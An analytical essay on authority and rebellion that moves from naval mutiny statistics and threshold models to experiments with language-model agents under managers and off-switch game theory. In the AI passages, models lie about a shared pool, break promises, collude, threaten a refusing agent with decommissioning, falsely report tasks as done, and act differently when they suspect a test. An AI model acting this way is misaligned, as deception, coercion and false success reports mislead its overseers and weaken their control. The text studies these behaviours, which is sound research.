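An equilibrium can be efficient without its violence being morally justified. "Efficient" means only that neither the government nor the local authority could do better without making the other worse off, given that neither can make binding promises. The authority may represent a single leader or a whole society, and the harm it suffers can include the killing of its members. People who die in an intervention gain nothing from the cooperation that follows. The model also counts protests as disturbances alongside terrorism, so it treats protests that a government wants to suppress as a harm to the government like any other.

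The first Chechen war killed about 50,000 Chechens, mostly through bombing. A villager from Katyr-Yurt, whose court case appears in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said the bombing of the village began without warning early on 4 February 2000. About 25,000 people were there, many of whom had fled fighting elsewhere after hearing that the village was a "safe zone". The legal scholar Bassiouni concludes in *Chechnya and the Laws of War* that Russia's indiscriminate attacks on civilians violated the Fourth Geneva Convention and were war crimes.

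The journalist Tom Stevenson extends the moral objection to indirect control itself and calls proxy wars essentially anti-democratic. Berman accepts that a government bears some legal and ethical responsibility for what its partners do, especially if it arms them, but asks what the alternative is. In some places, direct rule or withdrawal might well be worse for residents. Padró i Miquel and Yared's model can't be used to determine which policy is best for residents, because it compares policies only by their effects on the government and the local authority.

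## Mutiny in the Royal Navy

The local ruler in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model can neglect the job but cannot join others in overthrowing the government. A ship's crew could neglect its work and also unite to overthrow its officers. In the eighteenth century a British warship of 74 guns carried up to 500 men under a few officers, who lost control of the ship if most of the men refused to obey. Yet crews seldom rebelled. *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion* (Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood, 2015) identified 62 full-scale mutinies by single crews between 1740 and 1820, a period in which the Royal Navy used about 4,400 ships.

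### The captain's powers

A captain could have a man flogged without a trial, and officers hit sailors with a cane or a knotted rope to hurry them along. In wartime the navy filled its crews partly by impressment, forcing sailors to serve for as long as it needed them. Captains often refused shore leave because they expected men to desert. Basic pay had not risen since the 1650s.

Naval law treated almost any defiance, or even talk of it, as mutiny, and the penalty was death. Captain Thomas Troubridge said that a man who looked as if he was thinking was guilty of mutiny. *The Genesis of Rebellion* (Pfaff and Hechter, 2020) reports that courts martial tried more than 500 cases of mutiny between 1756 and 1806 and convicted in nearly 400, though most of these involved far less than seizing a ship.

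Captains also had reasons for restraint. They needed skilled and willing men to sail and fight the ship. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, read their logbooks, held a court martial whenever a ship was lost, and had plenty of other captains to replace them. Sailors accepted a great deal as normal. Merchant ships paid better and had milder discipline, but the work was heavier and the food worse. The weak point was the handling of complaints, because a sailor had to submit a grievance against his officers to those same officers.

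### Why one sailor obeys and a crew may not

A sailor who mutinies alone is bound to fail, but a crew that mutinies together may win, so each man's choice depends on how many others he expects to join. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's *threshold* as the number of others who must join before joining becomes worthwhile for that person.

Suppose a mutiny's chance of success equals x, the share of the crew that takes part. A sailor who joins gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails. Joining pays if

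x × G ≥ (1 − x) × L, which means x ≥ L / (G + L).

If L is 90, a sailor who would gain 90 needs half the crew with him. If a cut in rations raises his gain to 94, he needs only 49%.

Suppose that 20 sailors in a crew of 100 have sworn to act together. As ringleaders they would hang if the mutiny failed, so they will start it only if they expect at least 60 men to take part. The other 80 have less to fear but differ in how angry they are. The angriest will join only if at least 21 others have joined, the next only if at least 22 have, and so on. The 20 ringleaders are one too few for the angriest man, so he stays out, and so does everyone else. The ringleaders foresee this and do nothing.

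Then the captain cuts the rations, and each of the 80 now needs one fewer man to have joined before he will. The angriest now joins as the 21st man, the next as the 22nd, and so on up to the 100th. The ringleaders foresee this too and start the mutiny.

Each sailor's incentive constraint holds before and after the cut. A lone mutineer has a 1% chance of success, so a sailor whose shipmates obey does better to obey too. A captain who considered the men one at a time would see no danger. To be safe from rebellion, he also has to make sure that no group of sailors would gain by acting together.

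Even after the cut, no mutiny happens if the ringleaders don't trust each other. If the captain puts one of them ashore, the angriest of the others is again one man short, and the plan fails. Naval courts concentrated on ringleaders. Sailors responded with secret oaths and with the *round robin*, a letter of protest signed in a circle so that no name came first. Hechter and colleagues found protest letters and oaths in more than half of the mutinies they studied. A petty officer who helped plan a mutiny on the *Ferret* in 1806 explained that without an oath "we would not be able to stick to one another".

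The example leaves out free riding, although a sailor who stayed out of a successful mutiny would also get the better rations. Pfaff and Hechter think free riding mattered less at sea than in most rebellions, because sailors lived at close quarters and could punish a shipmate who let the others take the risk.

### Coercing one worker at a time

Economists have usually studied forced labour without any possibility of joint revolt. In the model of Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, an employer meets a worker who could get ū elsewhere. The employer can spend money on force, such as guards or a friendly court, which lowers what a worker who refuses the job ends up with. With g units of force, the participation constraint becomes

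expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ ū − g.

If the worker's alternative is worth 10 and force takes away 4, the employer has to offer terms worth only 6.

Force also leads to more effort. The employer cannot see effort, so it pays a wage only when the work succeeds, and each unit of force lets it cut that wage by one unit. That unit of force saves the employer 0.5 on average if the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if the worker tries harder and succeeds nine times in ten. Force is therefore worth more to an employer who wants hard work, and hard work is cheaper to get from a coerced worker.

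Force always leaves the worker worse off. It also lowers the two sides' combined welfare, because it is an inefficient way of moving value from one to the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that employers use less force on workers with better alternatives. Such workers are more expensive to motivate, so employers settle for less effort and have less use for force.

Impressment fits this model fairly well, since it took away a sailor's chance of a better-paid job on a merchant ship. But the model pairs one employer with one worker, who can only accept the terms or refuse them. Refusing is worth ū − g no matter how many other workers refuse, so anger can never build into a revolt. The employer limits its use of force only because force is expensive.

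Harsh treatment on a ship can either deter mutiny or encourage it. The threat of hanging raises L, so each man needs more shipmates to take part before he will join, while daily mistreatment raises G for the whole crew at once, which lowers the number each man needs. Theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

### Which ships mutinied

Earlier studies of mutiny covered only ships where one had happened, so they could not show whether those ships were worse than others. Hechter and colleagues compared their 62 mutinies with a random sample of other ships, which they did not match to the mutinous ones. They drew 284 *ship-years* (one ship in one calendar year) from a list of the whole navy and found usable records for 179. For the mutinous ships, they examined the year before the mutiny. They excluded the fleet mutinies of 1797 because those crews influenced each other.

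They divide grievances into two kinds. *Structural* grievances came with being a sailor: low pay, flogging, crowding, impressment and long service abroad. *Incidental* grievances came from misfortunes such as an outbreak of disease, a cut in rations, an accident at sea, or a delay in releasing and paying the crew at the end of a war. Sailors did not regard these as part of the job and tended to blame the captain for them. An incident also makes it easier for the crew to act together, because everyone aboard learns of it at once and knows that the others are angry too.

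The table shows how much each incidental grievance multiplied the odds of mutiny, after allowing for the other factors. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors. The last column includes ships with gaps in their records, which the researchers filled with statistical estimates.

| Incidental grievance | Complete records only | Gaps filled in |
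|---|---|---|
| A further 10% of the crew sick | 7.0 (2.4 to 20) | 3.6 (1.6 to 8.0) |
| Reduced rations | 7.5 (2.0 to 29) | 5.0 (1.6 to 16) |
| Accident at sea | 6.0 (1.7 to 21) | 5.6 (2.0 to 16) |
| Last year of a war | 5.9 (1.1 to 33) | 3.8 (0.9 to 16) |

Hechter and colleagues consider sickness the most important predictor of mutiny. The sick rate on mutinous ships was about three times that on the others, and the risk of mutiny rose sharply once a tenth of the crew was ill. Disease caused 82% of naval deaths between 1793 and 1815, compared with 2.1% from battle. It also left more work for the healthy men. Captains could reduce sickness, as Horatio Nelson tried to do by taking great care to keep his ships clean and supplied with fresh food.

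The structural grievances were less strongly linked to mutiny. Impressment, crowding and foreign service had no significant effect, although the estimate for impressment is too imprecise to rule out a large one. Higher real wages lowered the odds of mutiny in the complete records, but not significantly once gaps in the data were filled in. A ship with both structural and incidental grievances was at greater risk than a ship with one kind, but there was no sign that the combination raised the risk by more than their separate effects imply.

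Opportunity doesn't seem to explain much either. The presence of marines, the soldiers who helped guard the officers, made no detectable difference. The odds of mutiny were roughly four to six times as high for ships in a fleet as for ships sailing alone, and about 65% of mutinies took place in harbours and anchorages. These were poor places to attempt an escape, but 45 of the 62 mutinies resembled armed strikes, and a nearby admiral gave the crew someone to negotiate with. Mutineers achieved at least one of their aims about half the time, but in more than two thirds of cases courts sentenced some of them to hanging or severe corporal punishment.

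The sailors' own explanations differ somewhat from the statistics. In trial records and other documents, the most common motive was cruelty or excessive discipline (27% of mentions), followed by pay (16%) and food and drink (13%). Sickness has no separate category, but it may be included in general complaints of "ill-usage", the sailors' term for a captain's neglect or abuse. The mutineers on the *Panther*, for example, cited spoiled food, unpaid wages and the fatal neglect of sick men together. Men on trial for their lives also had good reason to stress their captain's cruelty.

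The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The fullest version of the analysis estimates 18 effects from at most 62 mutinies, and with so few events this kind of model tends to overestimate effects. Sickness is also not measured in quite the same way for the two groups. For mutinous ships, it comes from the last crew list before the mutiny, whatever the time of year, but for the others it comes from a list made in June. Missing records are probably a smaller problem, because the ships without usable records were about the same size and class as those in the sample. However, the records may omit mutinies that captains settled quietly.

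The effect of a grievance is also hard to separate from the effect of the captain. A careless captain might have more sick men, more accidents and less food, and might also provoke a mutiny in other ways. Hechter and colleagues would accept much of this, since they see all these incidents as signs of poor government. But curing the sick under a bad captain might then have prevented fewer mutinies than the table suggests.

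### How much flogging was too much

Historians disagree about how brutal the navy was. Dacam (2009), in *‘Wanton and Torturing Punishments’*, notes a recent argument that its punishments were consistent with criminal justice ashore. Punishment varied between ships. According to *Punishment in the Royal Navy during the American War*, the sloop *Wolf* had only 18 floggings in more than five years, averaging 15 lashes. In 1799 the crew of the *Impetueux* complained that Captain Edward Pellew had given men more than 100 lashes for trivial offences.

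Sailors accepted flogging in principle, and many wanted the captain to punish men who shirked. On the average ship in Hechter and colleagues' sample, floggings totalled about three lashes per man per year. They estimate that going from zero to three lashes per man lowered the probability of mutiny by 5.9 percentage points, while going from seven to eight raised it by 1.5 points and going from 15 to 16 raised it by 10.9. A quarter of the ships in the sample had mutinies, so the changes in probability would have been far smaller in the navy as a whole.

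The harm from heavy flogging is better established than the benefit from moderate flogging. In a simpler analysis, which assumes that every lash has the same effect on the odds of mutiny, each additional lash per man raised those odds by 19% (confidence interval 5% to 34%). A curve fits the complete records better than this straight line, but its initial fall in risk is not statistically significant. When missing data are filled in, neither part of the curve is significant on its own.

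Unruly crews may also have given captains more reason to flog. Hechter and colleagues checked this by counting earlier acts of group defiance on each ship, and found only a weak correlation with flogging (0.13). But this count would miss cases where captains flogged because they sensed trouble before there was anything to log. *Threat, Deterrence, and Penal Severity* (2018) found that flogging was moderate until 1789 and became much more frequent and severe after the French Revolution, when captains saw the established order under attack. In *Social Order and the Genesis of Rebellion*, Hechter and Pfaff conclude that captains who felt insecure punished more harshly and so provoked the resistance they feared.

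Severe punishment seems to have worked better on officers. The navy executed Admiral John Byng in 1757 after he failed to recapture Menorca from the French. *Encouraging Others*, which draws on 963 courts martial, found that captains related to a convicted officer fought much better afterwards, mainly because they had lost an influential connection. Each had to rescue his own career. The individual incentive constraint describes that choice well, but a crew under a harsh captain could also respond together.

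### Spithead and the Nore

In 1797 whole fleets mutinied. Prices had risen steeply during the war with France, and the government had raised soldiers' pay twice in five years but not sailors'. Crews at Spithead, an anchorage off Portsmouth, sent petitions that the Admiralty ignored. In April, the crews of 16 of the largest ships there refused an order to put to sea. Their delegates demanded better pay and food, an act of Parliament to guarantee them, and a royal pardon for everyone involved. No crew abandoned the mutiny, and by 15 May the mutineers had won.

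A second mutiny had begun three days earlier at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, and eventually involved 33 ships. These crews wanted everything the Spithead fleet had won, plus shore leave, a fairer share of the money from captured ships, the right to ask for the removal of abusive officers, and juries at courts martial. The government refused, cut off their supplies and mail, and made helping them a capital crime. The mutineers blockaded the Thames and held up more than 100 merchant ships, which turned the public against them. Ships began to desert the mutiny on 29 May, and the delegates surrendered on 15 June. They had won nothing, and the navy hanged more than two dozen men.

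The threshold formula suggests one reason for the difference. The government intended the Spithead pay rise to cover the Nore crews too, so they had less left to gain from a mutiny but as much to lose if it failed. Each man therefore needed more of the others to take part before it was worth joining. Having just given in to one fleet, the government also had a strong reason not to give in to the next, which made success less likely however many men took part. It then offered a pardon to crews that returned to duty, which made leaving the mutiny safer than staying in it.

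The leaders at the Nore tried to make leaving look impossible. They had every sailor, including those who opposed the mutiny, swear an oath of loyalty to it. Taking the oath was a hanging offence, so a man who had sworn it could believe that only a general victory and pardon would save him. The leaders also kept news of the Spithead settlement and the offer of pardon from the crews, or told them it was a fraud. They flogged some loyal sailors and fired on ships that tried to leave.

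Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran (2016), in *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action*, used the logbooks of all 33 ships to follow the mutiny day by day. Once a crew had heard the pardon, its risk of defecting was 2.8 times as high (confidence interval 1.2 to 6.7). Each earlier defection by another ship raised the risk by a further 17% (8% to 27%). Crews with more active mutineers held out longer, but this result is only marginally significant in this version of the analysis. Crews with more Irish sailors defected sooner, even though Hechter and colleagues had found such crews more likely to mutiny.

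The threshold model predicts this effect of earlier defections, because a cascade can also run backwards. In the example of 100 sailors, all of them join after the cut in rations, but the most reluctant joins only if everyone else does. If a ringleader then deserts, the most reluctant sailor leaves too, followed by the next most reluctant, until only the other ringleaders remain.

The effect of the pardon is less certain, because the ships where officers read it out were not chosen at random. Loyal sailors often arranged the reading, so the crews that heard it may have been close to leaving the mutiny anyway. On the *Clyde*, the first ship to leave, the captain read out the pardon and the men accepted it with three cheers. But they were attached to their captain, and only 1.4% of them had deserted, compared with 7.1% on the average ship at the Nore. The number of active mutineers is also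 uncertain. It comes from lists that officers drew up after the surrender, and they may have accused more men in a crew because it held out to the end.

Pfaff and colleagues conclude that an authority facing a united rebellion may do best to isolate the rebels and offer an amnesty to anyone who leaves. The offer must be believable and protect people from their fellow rebels as well as from the courts. At the Nore it ended the mutiny without a battle, but it would not have addressed the grievances the two fleets shared. The concessions at Spithead addressed some of them. An able seaman's basic monthly pay rose from 320 pence to 354 in 1797, and to 402 ten years later. Pfaff and Hechter also credit mutinies with later improvements in food and health care and with tighter limits on a captain's power to flog.

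## Groups of language models under a manager

Researchers can run the same group of language models many times and change one of the manager's powers at a time, which historians cannot do with a real mutiny. Each agent is a model that receives the rules and the history of play as text and replies with a move. The results are easy to collect but harder to interpret, because small changes to the text can affect them as much as changes to the manager's powers.

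### Ten tokens to punish and ten to reward

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, introduce the Hierarchical Game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and privately decide how many to put into a public pool. The pool grows by 60% and all five share it equally, so an agent who contributes c earns

(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 5.

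Each token an agent gives brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.32 to the giver. If everyone gives 20, each earns 32. An agent who gives nothing while the others give 20 earns 45.6, which is 13.6 more than if it had also given 20.

One of the five agents is the manager, who also contributes to the pool. The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gives a worker 3. These tokens come out of the manager's own earnings, so a manager maximizing only its earnings from the current round would never intervene.

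The punishment budget is too small to deter everyone at once. Spending ten tokens on punishment takes 15 from each of two free riders, more than the 13.6 each gains by free riding, but only 7.5 from each of four. Punishment alone therefore produces a tipping point like the one in Kleiman and Kilmer's model. The manager can remove it by splitting the reward budget among workers who give 20 and the punishment budget among those who give nothing. Giving 20 is then worth at least 25 tokens in rewards and avoided fines, whatever the other workers do, so a manager that could commit to this scheme would have enough authority. When everyone complies, the manager pays 10 tokens a round in rewards and receives 25.6 from the workers' contributions.

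### How much the manager adds

Seyedin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, usually in groups of five copies of one model playing 20 rounds. They count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude had a 100% cooperation rate without a manager while contributing an average of 10 tokens out of 20.

Grok cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one. Qwen never cooperated without a manager, but did so 56% to 76% of the time with one, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating. Even with a manager, 13% to 33% of the messages in which Qwen indicated what it would contribute still differed substantially from its actual contribution.

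These figures overstate what the manager achieved, because agents in the managed groups could also message each other, while those in the unmanaged groups could not. In a separate set of runs, messaging alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. That leaves about 5 percentage points attributable to the manager for Grok and at most 14 for Qwen.

The baseline is also unstable. Seyedin and colleagues did two sets of runs with neither a manager nor messages. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one set and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek cooperated 64% and 97% of the time, respectively.

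Mixed groups give a cleaner comparison because their members could always talk. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, every group cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the group that had no Qwen agent stayed at 99.5%, and the other five fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, the two drifted towards giving nothing by the last round. But four copies of Claude kept a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager.

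Managers could influence workers without spending their budget. In another test, a permanent manager running on one model supervised four workers running on another. The managers spent nothing on punishments or rewards, yet Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under a Claude, Grok or GPT-4o manager, well above their rate under a Qwen manager. Claude workers always cooperated, but gave about 20 tokens each under Grok and only 10 under Qwen. Perhaps the possibility of punishment was enough, or perhaps the workers followed what the manager said and gave. With only two trials per pairing, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

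### Salaries, secrecy and elections

Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round made the job worth competing for. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered other agents private deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 moves. With the salary, their rates rose to 23.8 and 26, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also made offers, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2. GPT-4o made none in either case. When agents traded votes for rewards and Seyedin and colleagues could trace the outcome, both sides kept the bargain only 18% of the time.

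The paper describes some of these messages as corruption, but its examples are fairly innocent. In one, Claude promises to reward cooperators if elected and asks for a vote, which is ordinary campaigning. Others only propose that two agents match each other's contributions. Nobody has checked the automatic classification of these messages against human judgement. Claude made many such offers and also ran the most productive groups.

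Some agents broke more promises when punishment was anonymous. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise. When punished agents saw only that they had lost tokens, the three broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises. Qwen broke about 21% either way. The small increases are weak evidence, because each condition had at most five trials and Seyedin and colleagues report no margins of error. Agents could also guess who had punished them, since only the manager could do so.

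Elections almost never removed a manager. The agents voted every five rounds, and groups whose agents all used the same model kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48, with the job passing between Claude and Grok. Incumbents won without being especially popular, because votes against them were split among several challengers and the candidate with the most votes won, even without a majority. A run-off between the top two might have produced more turnover, but the experiment didn't include one.

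### A manager who can take from the pool

The manager in the Hierarchical Game cannot take the workers' contributions. Many real managers can divert what they oversee, and Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, designed an experiment on people to study that power. Four players share a pool of $120. In the basic version, all four decide at once how much to take, up to $30 each. In the *boss* version, three workers decide first, and the boss then sees what they took and decides under the same limit. In the *king* version, the last player can take everything that remains. Each player earns

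(amount taken) / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4.

Taking $3 gives the taker $1 but costs each of the four players 75 cents, so the taker gains 25 cents and the group loses $2. Cox and colleagues also ran versions in which players start with private money and contribute to a common fund. According to Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, human kings took an average of $18.16 from the common pool but $0.63 in the version with private money.

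Borah had language models play the common-pool versions for 12 months. Whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to $120, but the pool is lost if less than $12 remains. Borah also added a king who announces the size of the pool before the others choose and can lie about it. The table shows in how many of five runs the pool lasted all 12 months.

| Model | No leader | Boss | King | King who can lie |
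|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All models (of 55) | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

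The $30 limit on the boss helped a great deal, even when the boss was greedy. Borah counts an agent as over-using the pool when it takes more than an equal share of what the pool can replace, which is $15 each when the pool is full. Under the limit, GPT-5's boss over-used the pool every month and its workers did so in only 8% of their moves, yet the pool always survived. Without the limit, GPT-5's pool lasted 3.8 months on average. A leader who shows restraint can also make up for greedy subordinates. In Gemini's king games, the peasants over-used the pool every month, but the king did so in only one of the twelve months.

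A selfish king should wait until the last month to empty the pool, so greed doesn't explain why so many kings destroyed it right away. Suppose three peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king who takes all of it earns $28 and ends the game. A king who takes nothing earns $21, but the pool refills, so the king can earn at least that much every month if the peasants don't change what they take. GPT-4o's king roughly followed the selfish strategy, taking about $15 a month and then about $75 at the end. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what was left in the first month, and all four agents together earned $42, against $953 in GPT-4o's games.

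The models could mostly do the arithmetic. When Borah asked GPT-4o-mini separately for a sustainable amount to take, it answered correctly every time. All six models in that test also chose the patient strategy over taking the maximum immediately at least 92% of the time, but they failed to apply this knowledge when playing.

Kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 months across those six models, usually by understating the pool so that the peasants would take less. They were told explicitly that the announcement need not be true, which may have prompted some of the lies. Lying gave the king a larger share but did not significantly shorten the pool's life compared with when the king couldn't lie.

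Borah reports that GPT-4o's king was the closest to the human kings, since it took $17.40 in the first month. But the people played only once, so their kings had no future income to protect. GPT-4o's king was in that position only in the last month, when it took about four times as much as the average human king.

### Written rules and enforced rules

No one can break a limit built into the game, like the boss's $30. Operators of AI agents more often write a rule into the instructions and rely on the agents to follow it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one in a simulated market, where two firms run by language models could profit by dividing it between them.

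They modelled the market on an earlier experiment in which two firms sell two goods. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity of that good on sale. One firm can make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If they compete, both firms sell both goods at a price of about 63, and each earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market so that each sells only the good it makes more cheaply, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800 a round, about 356 more.

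In one version, the firms' instructions contained a constitution that prohibited collusion. In another, a program monitored their output and gave offenders a warning, then fines, then suspension from the market. Offenders could return to good standing, and the system worked much as in Harrington's scheme. The lowest fine took 35% of a round's profit and the highest took all of it. On a profit of 1,800, the lowest fine is 630, which by Becker's condition deters a firm only if it can expect to be fined in at least 56% of rounds. With the highest fine, 20% is enough.

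Each version had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs. Firms divided the market severely in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written rule and 6% with enforcement. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written rule had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini's firms colluded more with it than without it.

To get this result, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the effect did not come from the threat of penalties alone. Firms in the enforced version also received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it, while firms with the written rule got only the same fixed text every time. Some of the effect may come from those reminders.

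A more serious objection is that the program punished firms for specialising and for dominating a good, which is also how Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion. The firms may have learned only to avoid what the program measured. Specialisation also doesn't always harm customers. In the earlier experiment, the firms often settled at around 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. That puts 85 units of each good on sale at a price of 57.5, below the competitive price.

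### Agents who write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make the rules. Five agents share a fishery from GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced in 2024, and each needs seven fish a round for 12 rounds. They can propose laws, written as short computer programs, which can cap catches, move savings between agents or exile a member. A checker tests each law and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically from then on.

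Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of communities without laws lasted 12 rounds with no one starving, compared with 75% of those with laws, although the difference is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest condition, the lake shrinks until it can feed only four agents. Every community without laws had starvation there, and only one of the 40 with laws avoided it.

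The agents often proposed exiling someone, which would have helped, but only 1.6% of these laws passed when the preview named the victim. Rehm then gave one agent the power to enact laws without a vote, which is the closest this experiment comes to a manager. That raised the number of successful runs from one to six. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units instead raised it to 11, and all five agents remained at the end in ten of those. The difference between six and 11 could be chance, but the reserve made exile largely unnecessary, while the power to enact laws without a vote only made it easier.

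Approval of a law depended heavily on how it appeared on the ballot. Rehm took a single exile law and changed when it would take effect. When the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, 8% of voters approved, compared with 55% when the removal would come later and the preview showed nobody leaving. About two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most of them knew about it. Anyone who vets agents' rules by previewing their immediate effects can miss delayed effects in the same way the preview did.

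### When a subordinate refuses

In these games, a worker who resists holds back tokens or takes too much. An AI agent in an office can also decline a task. Compassion in Machine Learning, a research organisation, tested how other models respond to such refusals in its Manager Coercion Bench (2026). The model under test depends on a colleague called Atlas for a simple piece of work, such as tidying a spreadsheet. Atlas will be decommissioned if it doesn't deliver, but it politely refuses every time. The model can write to Atlas again or report the task as done or failed. The researchers rate the pressure in the model's messages on a nine-step scale, from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

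Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations when they were its peers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one of 60. The models rated their own messages on the scale in these conversations, so they could see that it included threats. When the researchers hid the scale, the first four models threatened Atlas's existence in 109 of 240 conversations as peers and in 166 of 240 as managers. Calling these models managers made them more coercive, although it gave them no new powers.

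A model that mentions decommissioning may be giving Atlas useful information rather than threatening it, because the instructions make decommissioning a real consequence of refusal. Atlas was also a Claude model in almost every test, and the two Claude models were never tested with an Atlas from another company. The experiment can't show whether coercion works, since Atlas never gives in.

A manager who wants truthful reports from AI agents should at least make failure easy to report. When the models had no way to report failure, Grok and Gemini each falsely claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. When they could report it, Grok never falsely claimed success and Gemini did so once. Being able to report failure did not reduce the threats.

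### Prompts, newer models and real deployments

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer close to the best available. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and o3 from April 2025. The newer ones include Gemini 3.1 Flash in Borah's study and GPT-5.4 Mini in Rehm's, but both are small, fast models. Compassion in Machine Learning has since added Fable 5, Opus 5, Sol and Terra to its public leaderboard. Newer models are not reliably better leaders. GPT-5's kings ruined all ten of their pools, while GPT-4o's ruined two of ten.

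The effect of wording is hard to predict, but changing what an agent is supposed to want seems to matter more than changing the names of the roles. In Rehm's harshest setting, 34% of voters approved a law that would remove them. One added sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels barely changed Borah's results with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Seyedin and colleagues also found that it made almost no difference whether agents believed they were playing with people or with other AI systems.

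The Hierarchical Game is hard to apply to real deployments because its instructions tell each agent to maximise its own earnings, so an agent that contributes nothing is arguably doing as it was told. A company's AI agents would normally be told to serve the company, which would give them less reason to free-ride. The simulated market's instructions are more realistic, since a firm might well tell its pricing agent to maximise profit.

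Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the coercion study, DeepSeek's written reasoning showed such suspicion in 10 of 30 conversations when it was the manager and in 4 of 30 when it was a peer. It tended to make its worst threats when it was suspicious, so the study may overstate how coercive it would be in real use.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) argue that the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail under every structure. They had models run simulated governments of three types and used another model to look for abuses of power. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at least one governance failure in 10% of runs under the type with the most distributed oversight, 40% under one with a more concentrated executive, and 80% under a federal one. The figures for GPT-5-mini were 30%, 87.5% and 75%. One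 small Qwen model failed in every run under all three. Because the structures ranked differently for Claude and GPT-5-mini, an operator can't choose one from such a ranking without testing it on the model that will work under it.

The comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than the rates. Enforcement worked better than a written rule for every combination of models, and a cap on the leader never reduced the number of pools that survived. Both results have a simple explanation that does not depend on a model's character. A claim that a particular model cooperates 64% of the time is much less reliable, because the same model under the same rules can score 97% in the next set of runs. Most managers in these games act only after an agent has moved, whereas the supervisor of a working AI agent can often block an action before it takes effect.

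## Supervising a single AI agent

A supervisor can block an AI agent's action in advance only if the agent waits for approval and leaves the off switch working. People usually submit to such checks because they would lose pay, a job or their freedom if they refused. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) finds that a machine can have a reason to submit even without punishment, because it is uncertain about what its supervisor wants.

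### The off-switch game

An AI is considering an action but is unsure what the action is worth to a human. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human approve it or switch the AI off. Switching the AI off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A human who knows the true value approves the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain of 4 is the average loss that the human's veto prevents. An AI with the same goals as the human therefore defers without any threat or reward.

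Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. An AI that acts at once also has a 0.4 chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, the AI does best to defer as long as the human errs less often than it would. An AI that is 90% sure the action is good should defer only to a human who errs less than 10% of the time. One that is completely sure gains nothing by asking, and loses by it if the human could err at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

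People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues capture this with a number β that measures how error-prone the human is. With β at 1, the human approves an action worth −1 about 27% of the time and one worth −3 about 5% of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive the exact condition for an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It defers if

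|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

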